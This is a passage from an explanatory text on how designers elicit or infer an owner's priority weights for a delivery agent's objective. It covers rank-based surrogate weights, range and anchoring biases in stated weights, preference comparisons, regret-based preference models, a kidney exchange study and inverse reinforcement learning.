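An owner who can't put numbers on their priorities may still be able to rank the three swings. With speed first, safety second and quiet third, the weights could be anything from (1, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as long as they don't increase down the ranking. The *rank-order centroid* is the average of all the weight vectors that fit. For n factors, the weight of the factor in position i is

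w_i = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/n)

With three factors, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611, the middle one is (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278, and the lowest is (1/3)/3 = 0.111.

Other formulas turn the same ranking into flatter weights. *Rank sum* gives the factors 3, 2 and 1 points, and *rank reciprocal* gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. *Sum reciprocal* adds the rank-reciprocal points to a third of the rank-sum points. An *equal ratio* formula makes each weight a fixed fraction of the one above it, here 0.716.

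| Formula | Speed | Safety | Quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | A |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | A |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 | A |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | A or C |
| Equal ratio | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.230 | C |

The owner gave the same ranking in every row, but the choice of formula can change the route. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found the rank-order centroid more accurate than the other formulas it tested. Danielson (2023) explains in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that the centroid treats all weight vectors that fit the ranking as equally likely. It will therefore do well in any simulation that draws the true weights that way.

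Real people's weights seem to be flatter. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions. Sum reciprocal came closest on average, the equal ratio of 0.716 did as well on three of the four measures, and the rank-order centroid did relatively poorly. The comparison shows only which formula best matches the weights people state, and those weights depend on how the question is asked. According to *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models*, the centroid is a suitable substitute when people divide a fixed total of points among the factors, but not the best one when they rate each factor freely and the analyst then rescales the ratings.

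A ranking can also supply starting weights. The vaccine-ranking software in the Institute of Medicine's *Refinements to the SMART Vaccines Model* (2013) first converts a user's ranking of attributes into rank-order-centroid weights. Users then adjust these weights with sliders by considering how much a swing from the worst to the best level of each attribute matters to them.

### Failure to adjust to the range

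When the range of a factor changes, people usually adjust their stated weights less than the change requires. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978), 24 psychology students weighted six factors for choosing an apartment and six for siting a liquefied natural gas plant. They then repeated both tasks with a different range on one factor. In the apartment task, for example, the worst neighbourhood had 20 break-ins a year in one version and 15 in the other. The students were told to take ranges into account.

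Twenty students followed the procedure, which gave 40 revised weights. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct. This was a weak test, because the new range typically required a change of only 5% to 15%, which random variation could easily hide. The errors did little harm, changing the best option in three of the 40 cases.

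The researchers then tried a simpler task with a bigger change. They showed 69 other students three cars that differed in fuel economy and heaviness, and told them that fuel economy had a weight of 0.667. They then doubled every car's miles per gallon, which doubled the range of fuel economy among the cars and should have raised its weight to 0.8. In a group of 34 students, 24 said that nothing should change and five gave the right answer. The researchers told the remaining students that a change was necessary, but 14 changed the weight in the wrong direction and seven in the right one. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought that the wording might have confused this second group. They also suspected that the word "importance" contributed to the errors, since people use it for a stable property of a factor, as in "money is always the most important consideration".

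*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) later found that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods it tested. The error was smaller when the weights were estimated by regression than when people gave ratios directly. The paper also introduced a *range sensitivity index*, which is 0 when a person doesn't adjust a weight at all and 1.0 when the adjustment is exactly right. Monat lists the paper's results as running from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean.

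Some results in Monat's list are better. Goldstein (1990) found relatively high sensitivity when graduate students judged apartments with wide or narrow ranges of rent, but did not calculate an index. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sensitivity in five of six experiments and substantial sensitivity in the other. That experiment used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which people could not relate to anything they knew, so the range they were shown was their only guide to what a point was worth. With familiar factors such as rent or travel time, people may think of their own range regardless of the one the analyst shows them.

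### Effects of the starting point and the list of factors

A procedure that states the ranges can still bias the answer. In a trade-off question, the owner chooses a level on one factor to match an improvement in another, usually starting from the worst level. People who start from a given number tend to stop too close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose the delivery agent's owner starts at 40 minutes and stops at 30 when 28 would have been right. The matching speed score falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the weights become 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, which shifts weight from safety to the other two factors.

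If the owner compares everything with quiet, the least important factor, the bias reverses. They improve safety from its worst level until the gain matches the full swing in quiet. Stopping too early makes a small gain in safety seem worth as much as the full swing in quiet, which gives safety too much weight.

In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this with 336 people from six European countries. Participants chose between apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m). Each person compared the factors with both their highest-ranked and their lowest-ranked factor. The researchers also fitted a set of weights to both kinds of answers together.

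| Factor, by the person's own ranking | Compared with highest | Compared with lowest | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Lowest | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The average differences are in the expected direction and would not change the delivery agent's route, but for one participant the middle factor's weight differed by 0.66 between the two sets of comparisons. Fitting both kinds of answers together gives intermediate weights for the top two factors. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the combined method reduces anchoring, which is plausible if the two biases cancel out. But nobody knows the participants' true weights, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the intermediate weights are closer to them.

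Point ratings seem to have a different bias. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezaei in which the true weights were known. Both SMART, which starts from the least important factor, and swing weighting, which starts from the most important one, gave too little weight to the more important factors and too much to the less important ones. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that trade-off questions give the top factor more weight than either kind of rating does. Fischer describes this as a bias in trade-off judgments, but given Rezaei's result, it could also mean that ratings spread weight too evenly.

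Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives divided into three, four, five or six factors. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more total weight. This *splitting bias* appeared under several procedures, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers attribute the bias to people paying more attention to what is listed explicitly.

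In the extreme case, an owner gives every factor the same points. If the factors are speed, safety and quiet, safety gets a third of the weight. If the designer divides safety into collisions and theft, those two factors together get half, although the owner's concerns haven't changed. A designer can check for this by adding up the weights of the parts and asking whether the owner accepts the total.

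### When the weight itself depends on the options

The experiments on range rest on the assumption that each person has a stable view of what a dollar or a minute is worth but reports it badly. The value of a minute may instead change with the options on offer. Suppose the owner keeps the same speed weight after a 60-minute route has widened the speed scale. If the owner would still give up as much safety as before to save a minute, the unchanged weight is a reporting error and the designer should correct it. But a minute may matter less to the owner once such a long route is on the list. Correcting the weight would then make the agent trade speed against safety differently than the owner would when choosing from that list.

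Researchers can't tell these cases apart with a questionnaire about weights, so they look at choices. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of 20 products, including cinema cards, coffee and luggage (listed in the paper's supplement). Participants first stated the most they would pay for each version, and later decided what to buy at various prices. About one in five won $80 and might then have one of their decisions carried out for real.

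For example, someone might value five cinema passes at $30 and ten at $60. If five cost $32 and ten cost $65, they buy neither. If the price of ten then rises to $90, someone with stable weights still buys neither, because making an option worse can't make them buy more. Under *relative thinking*, the wider range of prices makes $32 seem smaller, so they may buy the five passes. Somerville found that price increases that widened the range did lead to more purchases. The average participant was willing to pay around 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

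*Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in more complicated choices. It writes the value of an option as w(Δ1)·u1 + w(Δ2)·u2 + ..., where each u is the option's value on one factor and Δ is the range of those values among the options. If w falls as the range grows, the person is a relative thinker. If w rises, the person is *focusing*, giving more attention to whatever varies most. If w is constant, the set of options doesn't affect the weights.

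In one experiment, 1,603 people ranked four paid work contracts. Two were the same for everyone with the same number of factors: £2.20 for a smaller counting task and £2.70 for a larger one. The other two widened the range of either pay or effort. When pay and counting were the only factors, there was no real difference in the share preferring the smaller task, which was 48.1% with a wide range of effort and 47.3% with a wide range of pay. When the contracts also included two other kinds of task, the share was 43.4% with a wide range of effort but 30.5% with a wide range of pay, so the wide range of pay had made people care more about pay. In a follow-up with only two factors, a small bonus for answering within 30 seconds produced a gap of 9.5 percentage points in the same direction.

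Bondi and colleagues conclude that people focus on the factors with the widest ranges when a choice is complex or rushed. This could explain why Somerville found the reverse with products that varied only in price and quality. It doesn't fully explain the results for simple contracts, where Bondi and colleagues found no effect but an earlier experiment with a similar design found relative thinking of about 10 points.

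Other features of a choice set also matter besides range. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added an option inside the existing ranges, and people's choices among the other options still shifted. In *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (2005), people moved towards the option with more of the factor that was easier to evaluate when the ranges of two factors were widened at once. Minutes are easier to evaluate than a safety score, so a longer list of routes could push the delivery agent's owner towards speed.

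An agent with fixed weights gives each minute the same value on every list of routes. This corrects any reporting error that varies between lists, but it overrides the owner's preferences if those depend on the list. When asking for weights, the designer can at least show the owner a list that resembles the routes the agent will face.

### How much the remedies help

Asking about swings or trade-offs makes weights much more sensitive to range. Monat gives the index in Fischer's experiments as 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. This may still be too little when the options barely differ on a highly weighted factor. Monat recalculated the example of the three cars whose prices differ by only $200, using weights with an index of 0.62. The Cavalier still beat the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94, although fully corrected weights favour the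 Accord.

People also have trouble sticking to the swing question. Parnell and Trainor found that students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to rating importance, especially on factors they thought they knew. Their remedy is a grid with the importance of a factor along the top and its range of variation down the side. The analyst places each factor in a cell, and a factor that is higher on both must get a larger weight. The grid also records the reasons for each weight. They support it with applications, including a 2005 study of about 100 US Army installations, in which three experienced analysts needed several hours to draw up the grid.

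Monat's remedy is to let people rate importance as they naturally do, and to use global scales. In Monat's main experiment, 42 graduate students and staff named a terrible and an excellent price for a family car, on average about $31,000 and $18,000, and did the same for fuel economy. These values became the ends of the scales. Under all 42 people's weights, the Accord came first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. When the same people gave swing weights on local scales, 41 put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts those six as errors because the Saturn was better on two factors, no worse on performance, and only $100 more expensive. Two thirds of the participants preferred rating importance. Global scales also did better in a similar test with televisions, but not significantly better in one with guitars.

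These tests make global scales look better than they may be. Monat deliberately chose options with nearly equal prices, where local scales do worst. On the average global scale, the Cavalier's price advantage over the Saturn was only 0.08 points out of 10, while the Saturn led by a full point on style. Even if fuel economy had no weight, price would have needed about 13 times the weight of style to reverse the ranking, so almost any weights would have passed the test. Global scales work only if the range a person has in mind when rating importance matches the ends of the scale, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of that range.

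A designer can also combine the two remedies by asking about swings across a global scale, as several groups of analysts have done. The weight and the scores then refer to the same range, so this does not correct for range twice, contrary to Monat's objection.

Using several procedures shows which weights the owner is unsure of. Parnell and Trainor suggest a similar process for groups, in which people vote on the weights, those with unusual answers explain them, and everyone votes again. If disagreements remain, the analyst checks whether they change the preferred option, which they often don't. In the delivery example, the disagreement does change it, because the owner's importance ratings favour route B and the owner's swing weights favour route A. The designer can then describe the two routes, one 14 minutes faster and the other safer and slightly quieter, and ask the owner which one the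 agent should take.

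## Inferring weights from choices between options

An owner who picks one route over another reveals something about their weights without having to think about them. For example, someone who takes route A over route C accepts more danger and noise for speed, and only some weight vectors would lead to that choice. From enough such choices, a designer can estimate the weights without asking about importance or swings.

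### From answers to weights

People do not always pick the option with the higher weighted sum, and they slip most often when two options are close. The standard model of this, which psychologists call the Luce-Shepard choice rule, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^(β·U). Here U is the option's weighted sum, and β is a positive number that is larger the more consistently the person chooses. The probability of choosing x over y is then

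P(x over y) = e^(β·U(x)) / (e^(β·U(x)) + e^(β·U(y)))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(β·U(x)), and writing each total as the weights times the scores, gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·w·(s(x) − s(y))))

This is the logistic function of β·w·(s(x) − s(y)). It equals 0.5 when the two totals are the same and approaches 1 as x's total increases relative to y's.

Route A's scores minus route C's are (0.4, −0.3, −0.6). With weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), A's total is higher by 0.28 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.16, so the probability of choosing A under the model is 0.54 if β is 1 and 0.83 if β is 10. Some other weights make the same choice less likely.

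| Weights | A's total minus C's | P(A over C), β = 1 | P(A over C), β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Equal (1/3 each) | −0.17 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | −0.19 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The designer looks for the weights that make the observed answers most likely, meaning those that maximise the product of the answers' probabilities. In practice, a program finds the same weights by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln P over the answers. This method is logistic regression on the differences in score.

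A single answer is a poor basis for choosing weights. If the designer knows only that the owner chose A over C, the best-fitting weights that add up to 1 are (1, 0, 0), because speed is A's only advantage. It is safer to track how plausible each weight vector is. If the three vectors in the table were equally plausible beforehand and β is 10, the answer raises the first vector's plausibility from 33% to 74%.

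If the owner never makes mistakes, each choice rules out some weights completely. Choosing A over C means that 0.4·w1 > 0.3·w2 + 0.6·w3, which is the same as w1 + 0.3·w2 > 0.6 when the weights add up to 1. The non-negative weight vectors that add up to 1 form a triangle, and this one answer rules out 77% of its area, including equal weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities when answers are error-free, and fits the logistic model when they are noisy.

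### What the answers cannot reveal

Only the product of β and w appears in the formula, so the data can't separate them. An owner with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and β = 10 chooses each option with the same probability as one with weights (7, 2, 1) and β = 1. Someone who picks A over C 83% of the time might care a lot about the difference but answer carelessly, or care little but answer carefully. This does no harm when there is one owner and one agent, because only the ratios between weights affect the agent's choice. It matters when a designer adds the learned objective to another term, or sums several people's objectives, because the scale of each then determines how much it counts.

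Simulations have to set this noise level, and their results depend on it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* scales each reward function so that the simulated person's preference probability averages 0.9. Real people may be much less consistent.

Factors that vary together cause more trouble. Suppose that in every pair the owner sees, the safer route is also quieter by the same amount. The answers then depend only on w2 + w3, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) fits exactly as well as (0.7, 0.05, 0.25), and more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them. The agent will predict this owner's choices perfectly with either weight vector until there is a route that is safe but loud, where the two may give different predictions.

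If the two options in every pair have the same value for a factor, that factor cancels out of s(x) − s(y), and its weight can't be estimated from the choices. Many fitting programs include a small penalty on large weights, which makes them report a weight of zero in this case, regardless of how much the owner cares about the factor.

Perfectly consistent answers can show how someone ranks outcomes without showing how much better one is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing costs 10 and declining the gamble is worth 0. Someone who always chooses the better outcome prefers winning to declining and declining to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. A moderate amount of noise is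 useful here because the frequency of people's errors shows roughly how far apart two outcomes are. The designer could also ask about the gamble directly.

### Choosing the questions

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, and many provide far less. Once the owner has chosen A over C, the weights in 94% of the remaining triangle also favour A over B, so the designer would learn little about the weights from asking about A and B. A better question would compare two equally fast routes, one safer by 0.35 and the other quieter by 0.5, because the answer would rule out exactly half of the remaining area.

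In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct questions that each asked a person to choose between two new driving manoeuvres for a simulated car. The program designed the manoeuvres so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the space of weights. This method reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new manoeuvres.

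Removing volume has a weakness when answers are noisy. Under the logistic model, a question about two identical routes has a probability of 0.5 for either answer whatever the weights are. Either answer therefore halves the probability attached to every weight vector, which counts as removing half the volume, the most that any question can guarantee. But the vectors are exactly as plausible relative to each other as before. Later methods choose the question with the highest *information gain*:

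information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known

For two identical routes, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. The gain is higher for questions whose answer the designer can't predict but the owner is sure of. In the example above, doubling the gaps to 0.7 in safety and 1.0 in quiet splits the triangle along the same line, but the owner will find the question easier to answer, so the gain is higher.

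*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared volume removal with information gain by having real users answer 15 questions from each method. Volume removal produced several questions in which people could not tell the options apart. Participants then watched one behaviour based on each set of learned weights, and significantly preferred the one from information gain in both tasks where the researchers asked. In the simulations of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), offering "About Equal" as an answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

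Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so these methods pick the best next question each time. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), this works well in practice, but the methods must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. The paper proposes choosing questions in batches instead.

Reducing uncertainty about the weights is also not always the right goal when they are needed for another purpose, as shown in work by Wilde and colleagues cited in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). If A, B and C are the only routes, the agent already takes A under 94% of the remaining weight vectors. The question that halves the triangle would improve the estimate of the weights but hardly ever change the route. Asking about A and B would reveal less about the weights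 but settle which route to take.

### How many comparisons it takes

With three factors and an owner who makes no mistakes, few answers are needed. The first leaves 23% of the triangle of possible weights, and five more that each halve what is left would bring it below 1%. Graded answers, in which people also state how strongly they prefer one option, can narrow the weights even more. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that such an answer can confine the weights to a single line or plane, whereas a plain choice only shows which side of it they are on.

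According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relatively few graded comparisons are enough in principle to learn the true reward if it is a weighted sum of known features. In practice, the paper's method is expected to need significantly more than p + 1 comparisons for p features, because designers rarely know whether the reward is a weighted sum or which comparisons to pick.

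Choosing the pairs well reduces the number of comparisons most when the options have no shared factors to learn from. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking K options takes around K² log K comparisons if the pairs are random, and around K log K if each pair depends on the earlier answers. With eight options, for example, random pairs take about 73 comparisons on average to cover all seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which must be compared directly because no other comparison settles their order. A standard sorting method needs at most 17. But sorting relies on getting each answer immediately and on people not contradicting themselves, and a few early errors can put an option far from its correct place.

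Two other things affect the number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a lower limit on how often a learned reward puts a pair in the right order. For any gap k, the accuracy is at least

(share of pairs whose true totals differ by k or more) − error / (k² × connectivity)

The error term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. *Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link the options. If people compare city routes only with city routes and country routes only with country routes, connectivity is zero, and a model that scores each route separately has no basis for ranking a city route against a country route. Pairs with nearly equal totals are also hard to rank, and halving k makes the subtracted term four times as large. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities to analyse how to collect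 comparisons. If an agent only has to choose well, mistakes on nearly tied pairs do little harm, so a designer may need fewer comparisons than the accuracy figures suggest.

### Asking which factors mattered

A plain comparison leaves out the person's reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected those reasons by asking people to say which option was better on each feature and to describe which features had mattered to their choice.

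The designer can use the descriptions to create extra data. Suppose the owner prefers route C to route B and mentions speed and safety but not quiet. The method assumes that quiet made no difference, swaps the quiet scores of the two routes, and records that the owner would still prefer C. The original answer implies that 0.3·w1 + 0.4·w3 is greater than 0.5·w2. The invented answer implies that 0.3·w1 is greater than 0.5·w2 + 0.4·w3, which is a much stricter condition and may be false. An owner with weights (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) could give the same answer and the same reasons, yet would narrowly prefer B after the swap. People leave out minor considerations as well as irrelevant ones, so the method tends to push small weights towards zero.

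Peng and colleagues tested the method on choices between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. In simulations, using both kinds of extra information produced an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than plain choices did. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, since the method assumes unmentioned features are irrelevant. The method also outperformed plain choices on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions, where a language model extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

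The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and asked each person 30 questions. The results matched the simulations. Judging every feature separately took people longer than plain choices and frustrated them more, but adding descriptions removed most of that burden. With 12 people in a group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. The participants also worked from reward functions that the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features counted. People consulting their own preferences may find it harder to say which features count.

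### Priorities for kidney patients

The best-documented case of inferring weights from people's choices and using them in an agent's decisions concerns kidney exchanges. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can join an exchange and swap donors with other patients. An algorithm picks the swaps, and committees often decide ad hoc which patients it should favour. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues instead derived these priorities from surveys in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which expands a 2018 conference paper.

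The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy should morally consider, and four it should not. People named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The next most common attribute, having dependents, came up only 18 times, so the researchers kept the first three. Their instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

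Each attribute had two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each of the 28 pairs should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 answers.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile i a value p_i and sets the probability of choosing i over j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). If p_i = e^(β·U_i), this is equivalent to the earlier logistic model.

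| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Bradley-Terry value | Evenly spaced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 0.003 | 0.993 |

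They also fitted a version with one weight for each attribute. The published table puts the results for six of the profiles in the wrong rows, but only one arrangement of them is consistent. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's value by 0.089, frequent drinking multiplies it by 0.132, and skin cancer by 0.291. Taking logarithms and scaling them to sum to 1 gives weights of about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.22. Like all weights, these depend on the ranges compared, so comparing 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds would presumably have given age a much smaller weight.

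The simulated exchange used the Bradley-Terry values only to break ties. The algorithm first found the largest number of transplants possible that day, then chose the solution with that many transplants whose patients had the highest total value. The number of transplants took strict priority, but it tied often enough for the patients' values to matter, unlike the finely measured scores of delivery routes. Freedman and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since nobody in the survey had compared saving one patient with saving two.

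In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients overall, with or without priorities. Patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match without priorities, but with them, patients with the most favoured profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Easier pairs found a match at about the same rate either way.

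The researchers then replaced the values with the evenly spaced ones in the last column, which keep the order but nearly erase the differences. The results hardly changed, either with these values or with others in the same order. Only the order matters when two solutions differ in a single patient, but the sizes also matter when several patients change at once. For example, the most and least favoured patients have a combined value of 1.003 under the original values, against 0.472 for two patients with the second profile. The evenly spaced values reverse this ranking, with totals of 1.993 and 1.998. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations.

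Exact weights can change who receives a kidney. If the algorithm had simply maximised total value, the Bradley-Terry values would have led it to give one kidney to a patient with the first profile rather than two to patients with the second. Evenly spaced values would have led it to do the opposite. Freedman and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry value measures how reliably people choose a profile, not how much more important it is to save that patient. They don't recommend using their numbers in a real exchange, which would need more levels for each attribute and input from doctors, patients and donors.

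### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

In robotics, people often compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual model assumes they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the destination is five steps away. In one clip a van takes two steps towards it, and in another the van takes two steps in the wrong direction. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

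Their alternative uses *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = best total available from the start − (reward earned in the clip + best total still available at the end)

The best total from the start is −5. After two steps in the right direction, the reward so far is −2 and the best remaining total is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps the wrong way, the best remaining total is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The logistic formula stays the same, except that the difference in regret replaces the difference in sums.

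*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this with people who had been taught a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards such as 50 for arriving and −50 for hitting a sheep. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On answers held back from fitting, the cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the model based on sums of reward and 0.57 for the model based on regret, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model therefore predicted people's choices better, though neither model predicted them very well. Both models nearly always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer than 100.

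The sum model also can't estimate the weight on time when both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, as they usually do, because a constant reward per step cancels out. A fitted reward of +1 per step explains the answers as well as −1 does, but with +1 the agent will avoid its destination to keep collecting reward. The regret model does not have this problem, because changing that constant changes which decisions are best.

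In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the sum model works as often as it does. They argue that if people answer by regret, the program learns how much each action loses compared with the best one. An agent that treats this as its reward still behaves optimally if the estimate is exact, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. But the learned numbers are not the owner's weights, because they depend on the particular map: the loss from a wrong turn depends on where the roads lead. A designer who reads them as trade-off rates or reuses them in another city could be badly misled.

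The direct fix is to fit the weights with the regret formula. This takes more computation because the best totals change with each candidate weight vector, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate them. It also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which they may not do in an unfamiliar task.

Another fix is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to calculate either sums or regret in the delivery game, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training brought answers significantly closer to the intended model. When the trained people moved to a new game, the effect persisted for sums but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, since untrained people already answered more in line with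 regret than with sums.

Rewording the question takes less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly towards choices based on summed reward, and the shift was statistically significant. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them towards choices based on regret, but not significantly. With both rewordings, the rewards learned from the answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. However, each group had only nine people, and the wording had less consistent effects in a version of the game with random outcomes.

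The owner of the delivery agent can avoid the problem by comparing complete trips. If two complete trips start in the same place and involve no chance events, sums and regret give the same prediction, because nothing is left to earn after either trip.

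## Inferring weights from observed behaviour

If the owner already makes the deliveries, the designer can learn from watching the deliveries instead of asking questions. Each trip is a choice from all the trips the owner could have taken. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that explains such behaviour.

### Why one behaviour fits many weights

As before, w·μ(π) is the value of a policy π with expected factor totals μ(π). If the demonstrator's policy π_E is the best one possible under weights w, then

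w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π

Suppose A, B and C are the only routes and the owner always takes A. The condition then gives two inequalities:

- A is at least as good as B: 0.7·w1 ≥ 0.8·w2 + 0.2·w3
- A is at least as good as C: 0.4·w1 ≥ 0.3·w2 + 0.6·w3

Weights of (0, 0, 0) satisfy both inequalities, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer another route. The designer can rule this out by requiring non-negative weights that add up to 1, but 22% of the triangle of possible weights still fits, including (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). An owner with the first set of weights would give up 18 units of safety for one of speed, while an owner with the second would give up about 1.6. Watching the owner take route A for another year wouldn't narrow the range, since each trip gives the same two inequalities.

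*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. It suggests choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the others. In the delivery example, with weights that add up to 1, this rule gives (1, 0, 0), because A's lead is in speed. The rule picks these weights without any evidence that the owner is indifferent to safety.

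The choice of reward matters most when the agent has to work in a new environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a designer who faces many very different plausible rewards is unlikely to pick one that transfers well. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) instead estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the recorded behaviour.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

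An agent that only has to do as well as the demonstrator, in the same place, may not need the weights at all. Abbeel and Ng proved this in two steps. Suppose the agent's policy π has factor totals within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Then for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results never gives more than the product of the vectors' lengths. The second step holds because the length of w can't exceed the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is at most 1. The true weights can be anything within that limit, so the designer doesn't have to know them.

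To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the largest margin. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm repeats the search, now looking for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, and stops when no weights give a margin above ε. At the start of each run, the agent picks one of these policies at random, with probabilities that bring its average totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The weights are used only to produce the next policy and need not resemble the demonstrator's.

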